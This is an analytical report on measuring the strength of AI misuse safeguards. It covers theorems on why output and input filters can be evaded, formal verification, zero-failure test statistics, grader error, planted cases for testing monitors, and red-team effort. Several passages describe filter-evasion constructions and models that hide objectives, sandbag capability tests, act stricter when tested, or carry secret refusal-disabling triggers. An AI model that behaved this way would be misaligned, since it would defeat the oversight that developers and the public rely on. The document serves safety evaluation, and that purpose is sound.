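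Rice's theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also allows an overcautious filter that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless, including many that are harmless. Antivirus companies have worked under the same limit for decades.

Another of their results holds for replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, and that the user may know how to reverse one that the filter's developer does not know about. If a filter forbids even one reply, every other reply could be a transformed version of it. A filter that has to block everything from which a user might recover forbidden content must therefore either allow every reply or block them all.

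This standard is so demanding that even a weather report could count as a disguised weapon recipe. A real attacker would have to choose the transformation without knowing which replies the filter permits, and the model would have to apply it without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often failed at such tasks, though this has probably become less of an obstacle since. The result also covers only filters that see the reply on its own, so it does not apply to the output classifier in Clymer and colleagues' example, which checks the request and reply together.

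Glukhov and colleagues also point out that individually harmless replies may be harmful in combination. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect this. But to exploit this gap, a user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, and the novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model may not know that.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show how a filter on requests can fail because it has less computing time than the model. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working at once. In the version they use, the solver has to calculate

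$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

by squaring $r$, keeping the remainder after division by $n$, and repeating this $t$ times. The person who made the puzzle knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give $n$, which provide a shortcut. If $t$ is large enough, the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not.

Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, it is possible to construct a model and a source of harmful requests such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones. The assumption about speed is realistic, since developers want real-time classifiers to use less compute than the model they protect. The model is much less realistic. Ball and colleagues design it specifically to find and solve hidden puzzles, and call its behaviour contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that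 works for every possible model, but it does not show that any particular company's filter fails.

They reply that flaws that first looked artificial have later caused real damage, as when a thief used one in 2016 to take more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show how often real filters will fail. Two further theorems apply even to slower filters, but they assume that the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a matching cryptographic key. Someone would have to sabotage the model first, which is a different problem from an ordinary jailbreak.

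For replies, Ball and colleagues construct a model and a measure of harm. The measure counts a reply as harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution, even though solving the puzzle would take far longer than any practical computation. A would-be poisoner could not solve it either. In a misuse case, an answer is dangerous only if its recipient can use it, so a filter has some chance of recognising what a novice can understand. A user who holds a secret key, as in Glukhov and colleagues' argument, is harder to guard against.

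Ball and colleagues' conclusion that no filter outside a model's inner workings can make the model safe goes further than their theorems. Neither paper rules out a filter that stops 99% of the attempts real people make. The theorems also do not cover a probe that uses the model's internal values, although Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anybody could guarantee its reliability. Nor do they rule out slower offline monitoring or account bans. Glukhov and colleagues recommend that developers treat filtering as a security problem and rely more on access controls and monitoring.

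### The case for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems to give quantitative guarantees, ideally with a proof. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, needs a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how well the system meets the specification according to the world model. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10.

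| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee in numbers |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests that allows comparison between systems |
| 3 | Tests that a program generates by filling in templates at random |
| 4 | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
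| 7 | Such a search, aided by internal states and starting where problems seem likeliest |
| 8 | Such a search, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | A proof as in level 9 that is short enough for people to read and check |

Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. For text, the gap between levels 7 and 8 is enormous. If a model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, there are $10^{100}$ possible messages of 20 tokens. A trillion tests would cover one part in $10^{88}$ of them. To reach level 8, a developer would need some reason to think that the result of one test could hold for a vast number of others.

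Most evidence about misuse safeguards falls between levels 1 and 4. Testing with a fixed set of harmful requests is level 2, and automated red-teaming is level 4. Human red-teaming has no obvious level and would probably count as ad hoc testing at level 1, even though a month of attacks by experts may reveal more than a standard test set. The levels reflect how systematically a method covers the possible inputs rather than how skilled the attacker is, so below level 8 they are a poor guide to the strength of evidence about a jailbreak defence.

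The safeguards also rank low on the scales for the other two components. A written constitution that a model interprets is level 2 out of 7 for specifications. Developers generally have no explicit world model for these safeguards, which is level 0 out of 5.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the world model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each one, the guarantee holds in reality with a probability of at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

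Their other answer is that an AI system can carry out a complicated dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough to model. This answer suits an AI that acts on its own better than one that answers questions, because with the latter, the person who asks decides what to do with the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. But if that range includes a reader who uses a chemistry lesson to make a weapon, the verifier would have to reject much useful chemistry.

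Another common objection to formal proof is the labour, since verifying even 8,700 lines of C took years. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to write most of the proofs, while people rely on a small checking program of a few hundred lines. This has become more plausible as AI systems have improved at formal mathematics. It would greatly reduce the labour of verification, but somebody would still have to specify what counts as harmful advice.

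### Parts that developers can prove today

Specifications are much easier to write when they concern who may do something or what has to happen first. Srivastava's refund limit would be an easy case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other early projects, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, machines that cannot make the DNA of certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

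A developer could also prove that its service always uses the classifier. The specification might require that no reply leaves the server unless the classifier has approved that exact text. It would not mention chemistry or harm. The proof would have to cover what happens when the classifier crashes or takes too long, and show that nothing could alter the text between the check and the delivery. A similar proof could show that only accounts on an approved list can use the model without real-time classifiers, but not that the right people are on the list.

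seL4 could help keep the parts of such a service separate. In some configurations, the seL4 project has proved that one program cannot change another's data without authorisation. A developer could use this to ensure that the model had no connection to the outside world except through the classifier. One difficulty is that the chips that run large models typically write to memory directly, which the proof does not cover unless somebody verifies the software that controls them. It may be simpler to put the final check on a separate machine.

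Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in ten, and a bug in the surrounding code skips the classifier once in every thousand requests. If the bug strikes at random, proving the code correct only reduces the share of harmful requests that get past from 10.09% to 10%. But if an attacker can trigger the bug deliberately, every request gets past, and the proof is very valuable. On Srivastava's ladder, such a proof would be excellent evidence for the design review at L1 but not help with the measurements at L2.

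### Whether testing alone can be enough

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that "testing is not enough" for systems that people must be able to depend on, and that engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails, and why it has the properties that matter. They think training a language model to avoid bad answers will always be imperfect, because the model has huge numbers of defects that are each very rare.

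This is a problem for testing. Suppose a safeguard has 10,000 separate defects, each affecting one harmful request in a million, so that together they let through 1% of harmful requests. A thousand random tests would find about ten failures. Fixing all ten would only reduce the rate to 0.999%, and an attacker would need to find just one of the remaining defects.

The history of engineering offers some support for Bloomfield and Rushby's claim. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. They add that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. The ChatGPT example is weaker evidence than it looks, because better tests might have caught what those tests missed. The same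 objection applies to the bugs that students missed in seL4.

More testing has limits, however. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has gone a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above about three per million miles, and ruling out lower rates takes proportionally more driving. The result may also stop applying if people start driving more aggressively around self-driving cars. Attackers deliberately change their behaviour, and much faster than drivers do.

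Bloomfield and Rushby are therefore right about very high confidence, such as a claim that fewer than one harmful request in a billion will succeed. They propose treating the AI as an untrusted component and checking its actions from outside, with conventional software where possible. This works for refunds. For harmful text, they concede that the checker will probably also use AI, and they want it to differ from the system it monitors and to be demonstrably more reliable. Since nobody understands the checker well enough to predict its mistakes, a developer would have to demonstrate its greater reliability largely through tests. For this part of the system, the sensible response is to make a weaker claim that tests can support.

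### Hidden properties and outside attackers

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a stronger argument, but only about claims that a model has no hidden objectives or will not deceive people. Some laws and standards expect evidence for these claims. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same test record as one that never had it, so the paper argues that the record cannot show that the objective is absent.

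Bayes' rule expresses the argument precisely:

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{hidden})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{absent})} \times \frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{absent})}$$

If both kinds of model are equally likely to produce the record, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the record does not change the odds. This requires a model with a hidden objective to conceal it perfectly. If the model reveals it in one test in a thousand, independently each time, it has a 0.7% chance of passing 5,000 tests, and a clean record would reduce the odds of a hidden objective by a factor of about 150. The strength of this evidence depends on how well models can conceal their objectives, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. Seth and Sankarapu say they would reconsider if evaluators began routinely catching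 hidden objectives without examining the model's inner workings.

They do not apply the argument to every safety claim. They rate behavioural tests as sufficient to show that a model has a capability and to bound its robustness. Most claims about misuse safeguards are of this sort, since they concern how the model responds to inputs. An outside attacker sees the same inputs and outputs as a tester, and a jailbreak that works for the attacker would usually have worked for a tester who tried it on the same configuration. Testers miss jailbreaks because there are too many possible inputs to try, though more skill and time can reduce that problem. Testers still cannot prove that no universal jailbreak exists, but they can report how much effort they put into searching without finding one.

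Concealment does matter in a few misuse cases. A model might recognise a test and refuse more strictly than it would with real users, making its refusal training look better than it is. This is less of a worry with a separate classifier that only labels text. Someone with access to the training process might also have planted a secret trigger that switches refusals off, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that cryptography can make such triggers very hard to detect. A model might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, so that its developer wrongly decides it needs no special safeguards.

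Seth and Sankarapu use refusal as an example of a claim that outsiders could check. In their proposed trial, a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. An independent verifier measures how often the model refuses, then looks for evidence inside the model. A probe should predict from the model's internal values whether a request calls for a refusal. Disabling particular components should make refusals drop sharply, and a comparison with the model before safety training should show that the training produced the mechanism.

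If all this evidence agreed, there would be more reason to expect refusals on untested requests, but it would not establish how long the refusals would withstand a determined attacker. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce convincing internal evidence that had little to do with its real behaviour. They report no results from such a trial. They consider the probe and smaller versions of the component test practical today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but think the full component test cannot yet be run securely on models with more than 405 billion.

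## Tests on fixed requests and planted cases

Suppose a tester sends 299 harmful requests to an AI assistant and the safeguards stop every one. The true failure rate may still be above zero. A safeguard that fails on one request in a thousand would pass this test about three times in four. The tester can, however, calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the result.

### What a test without failures establishes

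Let $p$ be the probability that the safeguards fail on a request. If the requests are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 299 requests, this gives 1%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty would have no failures. Srivastava lists how many trials without a failure are needed for three common targets: 29 to bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. For $n$ trials, the bound is roughly $3/n$, the same rule that gave three failures per million miles for the self-driving car.

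The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 29 clean trials, the true rate could be 9% or one in a million, and the test cannot distinguish between them. A single failure raises the number of requests needed to claim a rate below 1% from 299 to 473.

The tester has to choose the number of requests in advance, because someone who keeps adding requests until the bound looks good will sometimes succeed by luck. Similarly, if a developer repairs the safeguard after a failure and reruns the same 299 requests, a clean result mostly shows that the repair works on those requests.

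Two reports can also give different bounds for the same result. In the refund example, Srivastava's upper bound for 60 clean attempts was 6.0%, while the formula above gives 4.9%. Srivastava used a two-sided interval there, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. *BACGUARD* (2026), a paper on a system that blocks unauthorised requests to web applications, reports no false alarms in 1,732 legitimate requests. It gives an upper bound of 0.22% on the false-alarm rate, where the formula gives 0.17%. The gap is small, but a developer who had promised a rate below 0.2% would meet that target only if the formula were used.

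### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

Aircraft software engineers faced the limits of such tests decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would have to be about $10^{10}$ hours. Testers would on average have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or ten thousand copies for 114 years, to see a single failure.

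Developers can't avoid the problem by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement, because the bugs that remain are the ones that testing hardly ever triggers. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

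Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion and the system runs cleanly for $t_0$ hours, the probability that it will run for at least another $t$ hours is

$$P(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half. After a thousand hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of another thousand. An even chance of a billion more requires a billion hours without failure first, or about 114,000 years. Someone with good reasons to trust the system beforehand can claim more. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who can test for a thousand hours and wants even odds on a million essentially has to believe before the test starts that the system will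 run that long.

They also found diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal large faults early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system handled one input a month in use and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the test would be expected to take 16 days. AI classifiers have a similar advantage, because developers can run many copies at once. One of the classifiers in *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, takes about eight milliseconds per request. Bounding its failure rate below one in a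 billion would take about three billion requests without a failure. One machine could process them in nine months, and a hundred machines could do it in three days.

The main obstacles to testing a classifier are therefore not computing time but obtaining three billion harmful requests that resemble real attempts, and labelling them accurately enough that mistakes don't obscure the result. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe the same shift in ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct.

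In the same article, they objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on testing, such as a failure rate of one in 10,000. How far testing can go depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it and the budget. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

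### Requests that attackers choose

The zero-failure bound assumes that each test request is drawn independently from the requests the safeguard will receive in use. This assumption often fails because testers produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of questions. Suppose they turn 100 questions into 2,995 requests, and all versions of a question pass or fail together. The requests then amount to about 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3% rather than 0.1%.

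Matching the requests people will actually send is even harder. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert test results from one environment to another.

A failure rate measured on fixed requests can rise sharply when attackers choose the requests. Suppose 2,995 tests without a failure correctly show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but one rare wording gets past the safeguard every time. If somebody posts that wording online, most harmful requests may soon use it, and the failure rate could approach 100% even though the safeguard hasn't changed. Attackers can also retry. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5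 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. Srivastava therefore limits any misuse result to the version that testers attacked and the effort they made.

Passing a test on fixed requests still supports a useful claim about people who ask for something harmful in an ordinary way and give up when refused. For many services, these may well be most of the people who misuse them. The result provides little evidence about the attackers in Anthropic's threat model, who are prepared to spend weeks on an attack.

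Fixed tests are also good for comparing safeguards, because each one gets the same requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several of Anthropic's classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-team work. They first adjusted each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats, so that none could look better merely by blocking more. The best version of their probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. This result is good evidence that this version beats the weaker ones, but it is a poor forecast of how many future attacks will succeed, because attackers can adapt to the probe.

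Such comparisons are fair only if the developer did not use the test requests to build the safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues took their exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. However, when they combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weights that gave the best result on the test set, which tends to overstate how well the combination performs. The effect was probably small for their best pair, since equal weights did almost as well. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, recommends setting thresholds on separate data and keeping the final test set untouched.

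### Errors in grading the answers

Somebody has to decide whether each answer in a test is harmful. With thousands of answers, developers usually give this job to another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. If the true failure rate is $p$, the grader misses a share $m$ of harmful answers, and it wrongly marks a share $f$ of harmless ones, the test will record a failure rate of about

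$$r = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

Suppose the safeguard fails on 0.5% of requests, and the grader misses 20% of harmful answers and marks 1% of harmless ones as harmful. The recorded failure rate is then 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and most of the recorded failures are harmless answers. People can correct this with fairly little work by reading the few answers that the grader marked.

Missed harmful answers are harder to find, because they sit among thousands that the grader passed. If the grader misses 20% of harmful answers, a test of 2,995 requests in which it flags no failures bounds the true failure rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If it misses half, the bound is 0.2%. This correction works only if the grader misses harmful answers at about the same rate in the test as in the sample people used to measure its miss rate.

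Developers measure a grader's mistakes by comparing its decisions with human labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this with 600 responses and calculates both kinds of error separately for each subject and each AI model, although it calls these breakdowns preliminary. Separate figures are useful because a grader may judge chemistry well and computer security badly, but each figure depends on a small sample. If 60 of the 600 responses were harmful and a grader caught all 60, its miss rate could still be as high as 4.9%. If only ten of those 60 concerned biology, its miss rate for biology could be as high as 26%.

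Human labels depend on rules too. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, labellers must count a brief answer as a successful attack if the question needed only a brief answer. An attack does not count as successful if it simplified the original goal so much that the answer no longer addressed that goal. Different rules could change the measured failure rate of the same safeguard.

Cunningham and colleagues had to make a similar choice about replies that a classifier interrupts. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point while the model was writing, and noted that this may understate how often attacks succeed. A user might already have read something useful by then.

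### Harmless requests as the price of strictness

A safeguard that refuses everything would pass every test described so far. A fair evaluation therefore reports how often the safeguard blocks harmless requests as well as how often it misses harmful ones. *CT0* reports both rates for WildJailbreak, a public test set with 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all worded like attempts to get past safeguards. Its slower classifier caught 1,931 of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 30 of the harmless ones.

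| Classifier in *CT0* | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast screen, lenient threshold | 88.9% | 6.7% | 82.2 points |
| Fast screen, strict threshold | 95.5% | 16.2% | 79.3 points |
| Slower classifier | 96.6% | 14.3% | 82.3 points |

Some of these figures are much more precise than others because the sample sizes differ. For the slower classifier, the 95% interval for missed harmful requests runs from 2.7% to 4.3%. The interval for false flags is wider, from 10% to 20%, because the test included only 210 harmless requests.

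Making the fast screen stricter catches about 130 more harmful requests in 2,000 and flags about 20 more harmless ones in 210. The last column shows Youden's J, a common summary measure that *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) uses because it does not directly depend on how many of the test cases are harmful. The lenient threshold has the better J, but J weights a percentage point of missed harmful requests the same as a percentage point of false alarms. A developer worried about chemical weapons could reasonably prefer the strict threshold.

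Better training does not always avoid the trade-off. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes six rounds of added training data and one change of training method for a compact classifier that detects attacks and harmful content. The classifier repeatedly got better at catching disguised harmful requests and worse at letting disguised harmless ones through, or the reverse. Across all its tests, it missed 15.6% of harmful cases and flagged 26.8% of harmless ones.

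Refusal training has much lower error rates on the tests that Anthropic publishes. The company's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the rules and refused 0.08% (±0.09 points) of harmless ones. For Opus 4.5, the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives 99.78% and 0.23%. It calls the harmful-request test saturated, meaning that models now score too close to 100% to be told apart, and considers the refusal of harmless requests the real test. It also puts Opus 4.1's refusal rate on harmless requests at 0.13%, which matches the system card's figure for the model without extended thinking but not its overall figure. Differences this small are easy to misread when the settings differ.

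How often a safeguard flags harmless content in testing depends heavily on which examples the testers choose. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*'s classifier flagged 4.3% of harmless replies in one test set used during development, and 56.3% in a set the developers had held back. In *The Entanglement Wall*, probes that rarely blocked harmless requests on one benchmark more often blocked legitimate questions about the same topics as the harmful requests. Even the better reference versions blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 such questions. Chemists and security researchers ask questions like these every day, so an average over all users can hide a high rate of refusals for them.

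A sample of real traffic gives the most relevant figure for the average user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on the first generation of Anthropic's system, reports that the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 additional refusals. Cunningham and colleagues ran a later version in the background on real traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of queries.

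The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% makes the new design look better than it probably is. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, and two intermediate designs flagged less than the final one. The final design's clearest advantage over them was that it needed much less computing power.

Real traffic also contains cases that testers do not think of. When *BACGUARD*'s testers used a web browser, it contacted parts of the application that their artificial test data had left out. Their 1,732 legitimate requests came from a traffic generator, so the bound of 0.22% applies to simulated users.

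If a service checks each action against several rules, the error rate of a single rule understates how often people get interrupted. For example, if 23 rules each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless action, an AI agent would be stopped on 21% of its harmless actions. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, which tests 23 such rules, therefore counts how many of 312 harmless actions trigger at least one false alarm. For hazardous actions, it counts a miss when no applicable rule raises an alarm, and it also counts technical errors at the model's provider as misses.

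### Testing with the safeguard on and off

Testers run the same test with a safeguard on and off, because a low failure rate alone does not show that the safeguard caused it. If an assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of test requests with a classifier and 1.2% without it, the classifier reduces failures only slightly, and the low rate is mostly due to the model's own training.

Srivastava gives a hypothetical example in which failures lead to harm in 12 of 40 tests without a control and in 1 of 80 with it. The observed rates are 30% and 1.25%, so the control seems to prevent about 96% of the harm. But both samples are small. The 95% interval for the rate without the control goes down to 16.6%, and the interval for the rate with it goes up to 6.8%. Srivastava divides the pessimistic figure for the protected system by the cautious figure for the unprotected one:

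$$\frac{\text{upper bound with the control}}{\text{lower bound without it}} = \frac{0.0677}{0.1656} \approx 0.41$$

The results therefore support the claim that the control prevents at least 59% of the harm under the test conditions. With ten times as many tests and the same percentages, the ratio would fall to about 0.09 and the supported figure would rise to 91%.

The tests without the safeguard also show whether the requests can elicit harmful answers. If the unprotected assistant had given none in 40 attempts, getting none with the safeguard on would have been almost no evidence that the safeguard worked. The requests might have been too vague to answer, or the model might have lacked the information needed to give a harmful answer.

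Srivastava allows a causal conclusion only if the control is the sole difference between the two sets of tests, which means keeping the model version, requests, number of attempts and grader the same. Developers don't always meet this condition. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifier designs that were protecting different Claude models. They argued that the difference in models mattered little because earlier work had found that the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is. The argument is plausible, but they wouldn't have needed it if they had tested both designs on the same model.

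Developers already publish some comparisons of this kind, often in words rather than numbers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, and about the same with them. It also found that the safety instructions added to conversations on claude.ai improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Both statements show the direction of the effect, but a reader needs the counts to calculate a ratio like Srivastava's.

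### Planted cases and time to detection

Monitoring needs a different kind of test. A team that investigates its alarms learns which ones were false, but not what share of the misuse the monitor caught.

Testers solve this by planting cases. They add staged examples of misuse to the traffic without telling the people who run the monitor, then count how many the monitor finds. The zero-failure formula works here too, with a missed case as the failure. If a monitor catches all ten planted cases, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, or 69% by the two-sided method that Srivastava uses. It would have to catch all 59 of 59 planted cases to support a claim of at least 95% detection.

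Planted cases should resemble the misuse in the threat model and should not be recognisable as tests. If every staged account is a day old and asks one blatant question, a high score is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a patient user who spreads questions over a month. A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on how the testers prepared the cases, a problem the AI Security Institute raised in a November 2026 case study.

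Srivastava breaks monitoring into the probability $d$ that the monitor detects a failure, the probability $t$ that somebody then intervenes in time, and the probability $c$ that the intervention contains the harm. The share of failures that the whole process contains is

$$d \times t \times c$$

In a hypothetical example, $d$ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and $t$ and $c$ each lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The process then contains between 25% and 58% of failures, even though the monitor detects at least 70%. If nobody can ever respond in time, $t$ is zero and the process cannot contain any failures, even with a perfect detector.

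The share of harm prevented may differ from the share of failures contained. The two are equal only under certain assumptions, including that the monitor is as likely to catch dangerous cases as trivial ones. A monitor that mostly catches clumsy beginners will prevent a smaller share of the harm than the share of failures it contains, because the people it misses are more likely to succeed.

Testers should therefore record the time from each planted case to the alarm and to the response, and compare it with how long the attacker would need to do harm. An average can mislead, because if nine responses take an hour and the tenth takes a month, the average is about three days, though no response took close to that long. Leaving out cases that the monitor never detected also makes responses look faster than they are. Srivastava also wants developers to consider what happens when many incidents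 arrive together, since a team that handles one case promptly may not have the capacity for fifty.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

Suppose one exchange in a million is harmful. A monitor detects 95% of harmful exchanges and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges it will produce about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones:

$$\frac{0.001 \times 999{,}999}{0.95 \times 1} \approx 1{,}050 \text{ false alarms per true alarm}$$

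Raising the detection rate to 100% would reduce the ratio only to 1,000, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce it to about 105. When misuse is this rare, the number of alarms people must review depends almost entirely on how often the monitor flags harmless traffic.

This problem doesn't show up in test sets because they contain far more harmful requests than real traffic does. In *CT0*'s test, 98% of the slower classifier's flags were correct, since harmful requests outnumbered harmless ones by almost ten to one. With the same error rates and one harmful request in a million, it would raise about 148,000 false alarms for each true one. Its false alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in the test imitated attacks, but the 98% figure still wouldn't indicate what share of flags a reviewer would find to be correct.

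*SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial service for detecting harmful text, calculates what share of flags would be correct if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful. It uses the pessimistic end of the margin of error for both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. This matters most when a test finds no false alarms, because using the observed rate of zero would imply that every flag is correct, however rare misuse is. With no false alarms in 299 harmless messages, the true false-alarm rate could still be 1%. If 1% of real messages were harmful and the service caught 95% of them, only about half its flags might be correct.

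Developers can reduce the number of alarms by checking in stages. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe that uses little compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more, and together they flag only 0.05% of traffic. A monitoring team can also count alarms by account. Anthropic expects its attackers to need dozens of harmful answers, and someone who needs that many will probably trigger many alarms, while most harmless users will trigger none. Counting by account works less well when a chemistry teacher's ordinary questions keep setting off the same false alarm, or when an attacker uses many accounts.

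### Testing the reviewers

If reviewers see 1,050 false alarms for each real one and spend two minutes on each, they will spend about 35 hours on false alarms for every real case. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a useless measure of human review, and a developer who relies on it could fail to notice that reviewers had stopped reading the alarms.

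Srivastava proposes testing reviewers with planted errors at a realistic workload. Testers slip in cases where the correct decision is known, including some where the software recommends the wrong one. They record how often reviewers accept the wrong recommendations, to measure automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. They also measure how often reviewers overrule correct recommendations, because a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every planted case but make the service useless.

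Reviewers who typically spend a few seconds on each case and approve nearly all of them are probably rubber-stamping. For urgent cases, testers compare how long a reviewer takes to hand off the case with the time available before harm occurs.

Srivastava gives the claim that human oversight works a rating of Refuted if the reviewers have no power to block or reverse the action in question, however many planted cases they notice. Srivastava also gives no credit to a team's tests of its own reviewers when the safeguard is supposed to prevent severe harm. These tests are expensive, and people can game them, for instance by warning reviewers that a test is coming.

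## Attack exercises and the effort needed to break a safeguard

Red teams adapt their attacks to how the safeguards respond and usually report the result as the effort involved, such as seven hours of an expert's time or a sum of money.

### Why attackers' results come in hours or money

Suppose a red team sends a model 1,000 harmful requests in a week. The safeguards block the first 990, but then the team finds a universal jailbreak and the last ten succeed. The safeguards failed on 1% of the week's requests, but they blocked none after the team found the jailbreak. The useful result is that this team took about a week to find it.

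A rate also doesn't show how the failures are related. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts from red-teamers attempting six biology tasks. The other 6.5% could be unrelated lucky attempts or repeated uses of one reliable method, and a reliable method would be far more useful to an attacker.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries mainly about universal jailbreaks because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially. That is true if one failure ends the attack. With a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each exchange, an attacker would complete a 50-exchange attack about once in 200 tries and a 100-exchange attack about once in 38,000. But if the attacker can repeat a failed exchange, 50 exchanges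 take about 56 attempts and 100 take about 111, so doubling the length of the attack only doubles the effort. OpenAI's argument therefore depends partly on monitoring and account bans, which can stop an attacker from retrying.

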